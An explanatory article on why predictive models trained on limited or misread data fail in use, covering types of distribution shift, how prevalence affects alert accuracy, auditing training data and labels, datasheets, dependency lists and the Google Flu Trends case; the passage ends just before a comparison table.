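# Models trained on limited or poorly understood data: how they fail in use, and how to test and monitor for it

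## Why a model that passed its tests can fail in use

A predictive model is software that takes a description of a case and estimates something not yet known about it, such as whether a patient will develop an infection or whether an email is spam. Many such models are built by supervised learning, in which a program derives a rule from past cases with recorded outcomes. The developer tests the rule on other past cases, and if it does well, it is put into use on new ones, where it may do much worse. For example, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that a model hundreds of US hospitals had installed to predict sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) performed substantially worse than its developer had reported.

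A model can pass its tests and then fail in use even if its test score was calculated correctly, because a score that is accurate for the test cases may not hold for later cases.

### How a developer fits and tests a model

The developer starts with a table in which each row is one case, with inputs X (such as age, temperature, or the words in an email) and a label Y, the recorded outcome. The model is a function f that turns inputs into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. A fitting algorithm computes predictions for the rows, uses a loss function to measure how wrong they are, adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, and repeats. The rows used for fitting are the training data. After fitting, the parameters usually stay fixed until someone retrains the model.

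A flexible enough model can score well on its training data by memorising it. The developer sets some rows aside before training, often at random, and scores the finished model on this test set, which catches memorisation. But a random split also means that the training and test sets share nearly everything else, including hospitals, years, recording habits and errors. If a clinic's thermometers all read half a degree high, the recorded temperatures are too high in both sets, and the error does not lower the test score.

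Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, write the quantity at stake as an average over the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes:

R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

Here L is the loss on a single case, and p(x, y) describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss R is the probability of an error. Nobody can compute R directly, because p(x, y) is unknown. The test score estimates R by averaging the loss over the test cases, and the estimate improves with more cases. An error rate of 10% on 1,000 randomly sampled test cases has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points either way; with 100,000 cases, the margin is about 0.2 points.

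That margin covers only random variation in which cases were sampled for the test set. The target population, meaning the cases, places and period on which the model will run, may have a different p(x, y). R is then a different number, and more test data from the old source will not bring the estimate closer to it. The old score also does not help in choosing between models that score the same on the test set but perform differently in use.

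### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call it dataset shift, found that researchers had given the same idea half a dozen names and sometimes used one name for opposite things. The definitions become clearer after splitting the joint distribution into factors, which anyone can do in two equivalent ways:

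P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. P(Y) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs among cases with a given outcome.

**Covariate shift** means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes a hypothetical program that tracks opinion about a politician by sorting tweets into favourable and unfavourable. If Twitter doubles the permitted length, as it did in 2017, the tweets will look different, but length alone does not make a tweet more likely to be favourable.

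A change in the mix of inputs can raise a model's error rate even when the relation it learned still holds, because the model may not have learned that relation equally well for every kind of input. It can be weak on kinds that were scarce in training, and González and colleagues point out that this causes trouble when those inputs later become common. Suppose a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If the test set has nine younger patients for every older one, the overall error rate is 7.5%. In a hospital where half the patients are older, it is 17.5%, even though the error rate within each group is the same.

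**Label shift** means that the frequency of each outcome, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs within each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used where spam makes up 10% of messages. Spam is less common there but looks the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that a fixed model's error rates within each outcome also stay the same under label shift, because its predictions depend only on the inputs. The filter will therefore miss the same fraction of spam and wrongly block the same fraction of ordinary mail.

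How strongly an input points to a condition depends on how common the condition is. Lipton and colleagues consider a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence in an epidemic, even though pneumonia causes coughing just as it did before. The best decision rule therefore changes too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common groups whose measurements cluster around −1.5 and 1.5, so the best cut-off is zero. When the upper group grows to 80% of cases, the best cut-off moves below zero, towards the rarer group, and a model that still uses zero makes more mistakes than necessary.

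**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and outcome. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy, hazy pattern on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as in the cough example, so a change in P(Y|X) is not enough to identify concept shift. In the scheme of González and colleagues, concept shift changes P(X|Y) as well. The model can then make more errors on the cases it used to handle best, so reweighting the old test results will not reveal the damage. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three kinds of shift to deal with.

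The direction of cause and effect gives some guidance about which factor is likely to stay the same. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a change in how common the disease is can leave P(X|Y) unchanged, and label shift is the natural first guess. Covariate shift is the better guess when the inputs determine the outcome. Moreno-Torres and colleagues think this is true of card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud.

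Identifying the type of shift is still a guess. González and colleagues show that when two classes never overlap, a single change can satisfy the usual definitions of both covariate and label shift, and that a constant P(X|Y) is difficult to verify in practice. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors of the joint distribution change, because they considered them rarer and, in 2012, impossible to solve. Such shifts now look less rare than they assumed. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and he analyses a type of shift that includes both. The three names are best treated as hypotheses about what stayed fixed, since a correction based on the wrong one can make the predictions worse.

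### Gaps from the first day and changes after release

Any of these shifts can have been there on the day of release, or can have arrived later.

When a model performs worse in use than in testing from the first day, the cause is limited or misread data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe how social scientists find it easier to survey students at their own university than prisoners, and how lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they turned away. A model trained on such data has few or no examples of the people left out. Data is misread when the records mean something other than what the developer supposed. For example, a model meant to predict which patients need a blood transfusion might be trained on records of which patients received one, in which case it learns doctors' habits in ordering blood, including the bad ones.

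A model can fail after release because the conditions around it change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the changes that matter in hospitals into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For example, when an urban hospital buys rural practices, its patients no longer match those in the training data. When doctors start prescribing statins, models of heart disease risk no longer give the right probabilities.

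A model may perform poorly at a site from the start, or its performance there may decline later. Testers can find the first problem before release if they test on the right cases. The second has not happened yet at that point, so only continued measurement will catch it. A single measurement of accuracy a year after release cannot show which problem occurred, because both may produce the same figure. Telling them apart also requires a measurement from the model's first weeks at the site.

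Both failures often go unnoticed because the software keeps working. The function f returns a number for any input in the right format, so a chest X-ray model given an X-ray of a wrist will still return a probability of pneumonia unless someone has built in a check. The outcomes that would expose the mistakes may not be known until months later, if ever.

Even when a model's output visibly changes, it can be hard to tell why. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on records in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the X-rays must have changed. There may be an outbreak, in which case the true rate could well be above 5%, because the model was trained when pneumonia was rare and may underestimate it in doubtful cases. But a different mix of X-rays could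 also raise the count without an outbreak. Lipton and colleagues write that it is impossible to tell what happened without some assumption about what stayed the same. Staff would have even less to go on if a shift left the number of alerts unchanged.

### AUROC, positive predictive value and calibration

Whether a failure shows up also depends on the measure. Most models return a score and flag a case when the score exceeds a threshold that the user picks. Sensitivity is the share flagged among cases that have the condition, and specificity is the share not flagged among cases that don't.

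AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It measures only how well a model ranks cases, so halving every score would not change it.

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the patients who receive a score of 0.30 turn out to have the condition. If the original scores were calibrated, the halved scores would be badly miscalibrated.

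Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what the person answering them experiences. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on prevalence, the share of all cases that have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A hypothetical model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. A specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the condition, tests the model. A general practice, where 2% have the condition, then uses it.

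| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic (20% prevalence) | General practice (2% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| PPV | 67% | 14% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all patients | 12% | 10.2% |

In the clinic two alerts in three are correct, and in the general practice about one in seven, from the same model with the same error rates. This is pure label shift, so the AUROC does not move either. The overall error rate even falls slightly, from 12% to 10.2%, because the model does better on healthy patients and there are now more of them. Someone watching only accuracy would record a small improvement. (A model that never raised an alert would do better again, with 2%.)

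González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples that differ by label shift, as the clinic and the general practice do. By Bayes' rule, a score that correctly meant a 50% chance in the clinic corresponds to about 7.5% in the general practice. If the new prevalence is known and the shift is purely label shift, the same rule will correct the scores without retraining.

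Prevalence also affects PPV in hospital data, though other differences between sites complicate the comparison. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied a sepsis model at four US health systems, each running a copy tuned on its own past records. They set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC (0.92) and a specificity of 0.96, but its PPV was only 0.20 because sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the hospital visits analyzed. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC (0.85) and a lower specificity (0.88) but a higher PPV (0.26), with sepsis in 6.4% of visits. At Oregon's incidence, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct if its error rates had stayed the same. This estimate is only a first approximation of how a model would perform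 at another site, because specificity also differed between the sites.

### The order of the work

The steps are ordered by when each problem can first be detected. The first is to examine the training data, because a group or season missing from the records will also be missing from any test set split off from them. The second is to list the outside conditions the model depends on, such as makes of scanner or coding schemes, so that staff know which changes to watch for. The third is to test the model on cases that resemble the target population and on conditions that the training data lack. The model then runs at the site in silent mode, processing live cases while its output is withheld from the people making decisions, to provide a baseline for later measurements. Monitoring begins at release, but it is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand who will respond to a decline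 in performance and whether that person may switch the model off.

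## Checking what the training data contain and leave out

To learn how the training records came to exist, an auditor first asks who collected them and why, what had to happen for a case to be included, and what the label measures. The auditor then asks which values are missing, which instruments and coding rules produced the numbers, and which groups and conditions have few cases. The order matters because the earlier answers affect how to interpret the later ones. For example, having ten thousand records from one group is reassuring only if the label means the same thing for that group as for the others.

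In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google (2021) studied what happens when developers neglect such questions. They interviewed 53 people building AI systems for fields such as health care, farming and credit, of whom 23 were in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West African countries. They use the term "data cascade" for a problem in the data that causes further problems at later steps. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a given project.

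The percentages come from self-reports by interviewees whom the researchers found partly through personal contacts, so they are a poor guide to how common cascades are across the industry. The interviews are better evidence of how cascades stay hidden. Practitioners had no direct measure of data quality and judged it by the model's accuracy, which does not fall when the training and test data share a flaw. Cascades that began with changes in the physical world took up to two or three years to surface, almost always after release.

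### Who collected the records and why

Hospital bills exist to get the hospital paid, so a developer who uses them to study an illness gets only the detail that the insurer requires. Data collected specifically for a model have a related problem, because their quality depends on what the collectors stand to gain. A community health worker in India told the founder of a start-up that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data were good or not. Sambasivan and colleagues also heard of field workers who made up entries, and of high payments that led collectors to over-sample.

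Some bad data come from honest mistakes. On one wildlife project, collectors forgot to reset a GPS app, which then logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes, and the developer could not use the data. An auditor who sees only the finished table may miss such problems, and should talk to the people who filled it in.

### What had to happen for a case to enter the records

A lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused, but a new model will have to score people like them.

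If the lender refused everyone below a certain income, the records contain no borrowers below that level, and the model's estimates for applicants below it are extrapolated from richer borrowers. An auditor can find this gap by comparing borrowers' incomes with those of all applicants, provided the lender kept the refused applications.

The gap is harder to find when loan officers relied on something they did not write down. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants with irregular incomes, 200 have a guarantor. Of those with a guarantor, 5% would default, compared with 30% of those without one. The officers lend only to the 200 but do not record the guarantors. The records therefore show a 5% default rate for irregular earners, although 25% of all 1,000 would default (10 of the 200 and 240 of the other 800). A model trained on these records will score irregular earners as safe. A lender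 that then lets the model decide will lend to many people without guarantors and lose money on them.

The records give P(Y | X, accepted), but the lender needs P(Y | X). The two are equal if, among applicants with the same recorded inputs, acceptance was unrelated to the chance of repaying. Here it was strongly related. A test set drawn at random from the same records won't reveal the problem, because 5% of the irregular earners in it will default, just as the model predicts.

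To close the gap, the lender can start recording guarantors, or it can accept a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and track whether they repay. The second option gives direct evidence, but in this example about 30 of every 100 such loans would default.

Selection of this kind also occurs outside lending. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed an Indian conservation team that had built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed the predicted locations, and the team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Sending scarce patrols to the wrong places could have moved poaching elsewhere and distorted the next round of data, since patrols mostly find attacks in the places they visit.

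People who see doctors more often have more chances to be diagnosed. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. All three are signs of heavy health care use, but none is relevant to stroke.

### What the label measures

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome that matters, as when a developer uses billing codes to decide which past patients had sepsis. The best-documented failure of a proxy label involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' later health.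 Outsiders rarely get this much data on a commercial product.

The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

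The disparity came from the algorithm's label, which was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Race was not an input. Care for the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers give barriers to getting care and the way the health system treats Black patients as likely reasons. A model that predicts costs correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A calibration check by race that used costs as the outcome would therefore have missed the disparity.

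To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's records. They used the same method each time, left race out, and changed only what the model predicted. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group (the top 3%). When it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, they made up 26.7%. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group picked by the cost model.

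The study also reports a larger and better-known figure, a rise in the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. That rise came from a simulation, not from retraining on a different label. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

Doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the Black share of enrollment to 26.9%.

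The main study covered one hospital, but the developer later repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the disparity, according to the Science News article *Bias in a common health care algorithm disproportionately hurts black patients*. Retraining the algorithm on other measures as well as costs reduced the disparity. However, the number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, since only diagnosed conditions are counted. If Black patients went undiagnosed more often, the study understated the disparity.

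*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label, and that the fault was an ethical one in the choice of what to measure. The paper is right about checks that compare scores with cost, but an ordinary comparison of scores with illness exposed the problem. An auditor can test any suspected proxy in the same way, by identifying the outcome that the decision is really about, finding a second measure of it, and comparing groups on that measure at equal scores. If no second measure exists, someone has to collect one for at least a sample of cases.

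### Wrong labels

Even when labels measure the right thing, some can be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to find suspicious ones. They predicted each case's label with a model that had not been trained on that label, estimated how often each class was mislabelled as each other class, and flagged the cases where the predictions most strongly favoured a different label. Five paid online workers then looked at each flagged case, or at a sample of them in the two largest collections. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

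About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it was about 6%. The ImageNet figure is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts checked a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they objected to 16% of the labels, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. But more than half of these objections concerned images that fitted two labels, so the share of labels that are plainly wrong is much smaller.

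Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 image models on ImageNet using the original labels and then corrected ones. The ranking hardly changed on the dataset as a whole, but it nearly reversed on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce systematic mistakes in the labels. In a dataset with more label errors, a developer who trusts the recorded labels could therefore pick the wrong model. Part of the reversal may be due to the method, because the team flagged the ImageNet errors with ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18. The flagged images were therefore ones for which that type of model already predicted a different label from the original.

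A developer can use the same procedure to decide which labels to check first. It is least likely to catch mistakes that every labeler made in the same way, since a model trained on the labels will learn those too. It would not have flagged the costs in the hospital study, which were accurate as costs. A more basic check is to have experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. Sometimes even relabeling is impossible. A practitioner in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that 10–15% of insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong and that nobody could now correct them.

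### Missing values, instruments and coding rules

Values are often missing for reasons connected with the outcome. Suppose doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who look ill. If the developer fills in missing results with the average recorded result, most patients who looked well will be given a result typical of sick patients. Adding a column for whether the doctor ordered the test avoids this, but the model may then rely on doctors' ordering habits, which can change.

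A missing value can also be the most important sign in the record. One researcher described a system that tracked whether older people took their medication. It stopped receiving data from one user, who had died. The researcher worried that a gap in mental health data could also mean that someone was getting worse, just when the data would be most useful. The auditor should compare outcomes between cases with and without each value, and count missing values by site and month. If a value is missing for every patient at one hospital until a particular date, the hospital probably changed its software then.

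Recorded values also depend on equipment and conventions. Eye-disease models trained on clean images failed on images with small specks of dust. A clean-energy team whose power-plant records lacked proper time information assumed the times and matched the records to the wrong satellite images. Another practitioner complained of datasets that mixed "Lagos" and "Lagos State". To find such problems, the auditor can plot each input by device, site and month, and ask the people who kept the records about every sudden jump, because the plot alone cannot show which jumps reflect real changes in the patients or customers.

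### Groups and conditions with few cases

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of groups, as in the earlier example of younger and older patients, and the effect is larger when one group is almost absent from the test data. Suppose a model is right for 95% of cases in group A and 70% in group B:

| | Share of cases from group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 2% | 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 70% = 94.5% |
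| Users | 30% | 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5% |

Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal the difference, but only with enough cases from each. Group B makes up 2% of the data, so a random test set of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 from that group. If the model gets 14 of those 20 right, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so its true accuracy for the group could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 90%. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 320 cases from group B, which would require a random test set of about 16,000. It is usually cheaper to collect extra cases from the group.

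Even a large dataset can have too few training examples from a small group, because the model needs examples of each outcome within the group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records come from group B. If 5% of those show the condition, the model has ten positive cases from the group to learn from. Combinations of characteristics are rarer than each characteristic alone. If one in ten of group B's records comes from a night shift, the model has only about 20 such records.

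The auditor should count cases for each combination of outcome, group and condition, and compare the counts with the target population. The conditions to count depend on the subject. One clean-energy developer trained a model on satellite images of the northeastern US and could not use it at the intended location, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. Someone who knew that location could have named those conditions in advance.

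Collecting more records from an underrepresented group helps only if the labels are sound. The hospital study included almost 12,000 patient-years of data from Black patients, but a model trained on those records to predict cost still selected too few Black patients.

### Datasheets, and whether they can be trusted

The answers to these questions are of little use to the next developer unless someone writes them down. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed a standard document for this, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components and list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet has more than fifty questions on why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what uses the dataset is suitable for and who maintains it. These include whether the dataset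 holds all possible cases or a sample, and whether information about people came from those people or from third parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording why the developer filled in missing values in a particular way and what the filled-in cells now mean.

A common objection is that such documents are incomplete or out of date in practice. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories, against a list based largely on the datasheet. Very few pages contained more than half of the applicable items. These are the items closest to the audit questions:

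| Item | Share of datasets with the information |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the dataset | 57% |
| How the cases were obtained | 53% |
| Missing values | 50% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| Dates of collection | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

Only 38% of the pages had information about updates, and none listed corrections or explained what happened to older versions. The study is limited as evidence of current practice because it first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, although the preprint dates from 2025, and one of the repositories, Hugging Face, had grown nearly tenfold since the team collected its data. Rondina and colleagues also recorded only whether information was present, so some of it may be wrong. Private records, such as a hospital's or a bank's, may be better or worse documented.

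Newer work suggests that the imbalance persists. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that the dataset documents it analysed covered technical details fairly well but gave little information on privacy, legal matters and limitations. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has tightened its rules for dataset papers since 2021, but *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that these rules still mostly emphasise descriptive information.

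Defenders of datasheets can reply that people fill in what a form asks for. Links to papers that used the dataset appeared on 92% of the Hugging Face pages and all of the UC Irvine repository's pages, but on none of the pages in the other two repositories. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the repositories' forms. An organisation that refuses any dataset without collection dates will probably get the dates, but it still has to check that they are right. Even a blank field is useful, because the auditor can see from it what to ask.

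When a dataset is documented also matters. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) presents full datasheets for three popular datasets, written long after the data were created, and concludes that limited resources ruled out doing the same for many more. By contrast, an aquaculture team interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues took detailed notes while collecting data in a Nordic ocean. A note of when the team stopped for lunch later helped to explain a fault and saved a large part of the dataset.

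The objection therefore justifies checking a datasheet, but it is a weak reason to do without one. An auditor can test the easy claims against the records, such as the dates, the number of cases in each group and a sample of the labels. If those are wrong, the claims that are harder to test deserve little confidence. Anyone who later changes the data should issue a new datasheet with the new version, so that developers can tell which records each datasheet describes.

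## Listing the outside conditions a model depends on

A datasheet describes how the records came about only up to the last record, but the model will run after that. A dependency list, written before release, covers this later period by listing the outside conditions the predictions depend on, such as what customers buy, how a supplier formats its data, or when a bank counts a payment as late.

### Writing the list

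The list has an entry for each input and at least one for the outcome. In each entry, the developer records who or what produces the quantity, what it depends on (a rule, price, interface, device or habit), how fast that could change, and what staff would see if it did.

A bank's model of which mortgage borrowers will default might use recent missed payments as an input. The bank's payment system counts these using the bank's rule for what qualifies as missed, and that rule can change within days. If lenders let borrowers postpone payments, as many did in 2020, someone who has lost a job and stopped paying may show no missed payments. The earliest signal of such a change is the announcement, followed by the number of borrowers who take up the offer. Both come months before any change in the default rate. The outcome needs its own entry in the list because recorded defaults depend on the same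 rule. While payments are on hold, the bank will record fewer defaults whatever the state of its borrowers' finances.

Some conditions change much faster than that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index lost $136 billion in value and recovered three minutes later. CSET puts part of the blame on trading programs that rated the tweet as reliable. A weekly review would be too slow to catch a change like this, so the program needs an automatic check, such as whether any other news agency has the story. A calendar reminder is enough for a coding scheme that changes once a year.

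CSET also warns that machine learning performs worst where people gain by misleading it, as in fraud detection. The entry should therefore record whether the people who produce an input have a reason to alter it.

The developer should then compare how quickly each condition could change with how long it takes to learn the true outcome. If a condition can change in a week and outcomes take three months to arrive, the model may make bad predictions for three months before anyone can see the problem in its error rate. Staff then need an earlier signal, or a limit on how much they act on the model's advice in the meantime.

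### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

Google Flu Trends is a well-documented case of a model whose outside conditions changed. Google launched it in November 2008. It used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the official figure after one to two weeks, while Google could publish an estimate after about a day.

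A program chose the search terms. As Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, explain, Google's engineers counted the 50 million most common US searches week by week and measured how closely each one had followed the CDC's figures. They then added the 45 best-fitting searches together into a single quantity, Q, the share of all searches that these terms made up. A simple equation turned Q into an estimate of I, the share of visits due to flu-like illness:

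logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The engineers estimated the single coefficient α from 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in nine regions. But the data covered only four flu seasons, and flu tends to rise and fall at similar times in different regions. Out of 50 million candidate searches, many will fit four winters of flu data just because they are also more common in winter. The 100 best-fitting searches included some about high school basketball, though none of those were among the final 45.

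The engineers tested for overfitting by holding out one season at a time, and the model did about as well on that season as on the seasons used for fitting. However, the held-out season was always another ordinary winter, so a search term that tracked winter rather than flu would also have passed.

### The missed wave of 2009

In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 flu reached the United States, and Flu Trends missed the outbreak almost completely. For *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) added up the weekly illness above the normal level for the time of year. The total for the spring wave was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC's figures and 0.3 in the Flu Trends estimates.

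Cook and colleagues, a team from Google and the CDC, found that searches about complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis had supplied 48% of the model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the level of illness suggested, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the CDC's figures. The model had depended on people looking up complications in a fixed proportion to the amount of flu, and nobody had listed that condition.

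The team could not establish why search habits changed. People may search differently when they fall ill in summer. There is also some evidence that people with mild illness went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the CDC's official figure even if flu had not become more common.

Correlation would have been an unreliable way to detect the model's errors. Cook and colleagues calculated a correlation of only 0.29 for the first wave, after leaving out two weeks of intense news coverage. Olson and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.91 for the early wave (R² is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for), although the model had missed 97% of the excess illness. Both measures reflect whether two series rise and fall together, so a model can score well on them even when its estimates are far too low.

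In September 2009 Google released a new version that used about 160 search terms, with searches about symptoms making up most of the volume. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, but the engineers had trained it on that wave. The second wave, from August to December, is a fairer test because most of it came after the training data ended. In that wave, the new version's typical error was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old version.

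### Why the later estimates were too high

The new version later made the opposite error and overestimated flu. According to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.56% of visits in the week of 13 January 2013. The CDC's figure was 4.52%. Olson and colleagues found that its estimates showed the epidemic starting eight weeks earlier and peaking three weeks later than the CDC's data did.

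*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), a follow-up to the same researchers' article in *Science*, notes that the estimates were also too high in the 2011–12 season. Between August 2011 and September 2013, they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

In Copeland, Romano and colleagues' *Google Disease Trends* (2013), Google's engineers acknowledged the 2012 overestimate and attributed it to alarming news coverage that had led worried people to search for flu. When they launched the system, they had warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates.

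News coverage could explain a sharp peak in January 2013, but it doesn't explain two years of overestimates well. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* argues that changes to Google's search engine were probably at least part of the cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone with a cold who sees flu suggested may well search for it, and the model would treat that search as a sign of flu. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors.

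This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published the full list of search terms or the raw data, so outsiders could not remove the suspect searches and rerun the model. CSET considers the exact causes still unknown. Both explanations may be right, since suggested searches would add to those the news had already prompted.

A dependency list for Flu Trends might have had these entries:

| Condition | Who or what controls it | How fast it can change | Signal of a change |
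|---|---|---|---|
| People with flu search for the same things each season | The public and the strain of virus | Weeks | Some flu searches rise while others do not |
| Healthy people seldom search for flu | The public and the news media | Overnight | A jump in news stories about flu |
| The search page does not prompt flu searches | Google's search engineers | Any software release | Release notes; the share of searches that follow a suggestion |
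| Flu comes in winter | The virus | Weeks | Laboratory reports of flu out of season |
| Ill people see a doctor at a steady rate (the outcome) | Patients, fees and public advice | Weeks | Surveys of people with symptoms |

Such a table is easier to write with hindsight, but Google was unusually well placed to write the third row because its own staff were making the changes. The Flu Trends engineers could have asked their colleagues for notice of any change to health searches. They could then have run the model separately on searches from users with the old page and users with the new one.

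### Combining searches with official figures

Google had planned to update the model every year, but it kept the same search terms from 2010. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) showed in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* how much more a model could do with the official figures as they came in. Their model, ARGO, has this general form:

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ(t) + error

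Here y(t) measures flu activity in the current week, y(t − j) is the CDC's figure from j weeks earlier, and Xᵢ(t) is how often people made search i in the current week. The program refits the weights α and β each week on the previous two years of data, with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. It used 14 of the 100 candidate searches in an average week. If a search stops tracking flu activity, its weight shrinks as new official figures arrive, without anyone having to work out why it stopped.

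Yang and colleagues compared the methods on data from March 2009 to July 2015. Their baseline repeats the CDC's figure for the previous week. In the table, a value of 1 means the same typical error (root mean square error) as the baseline, and lower is better.

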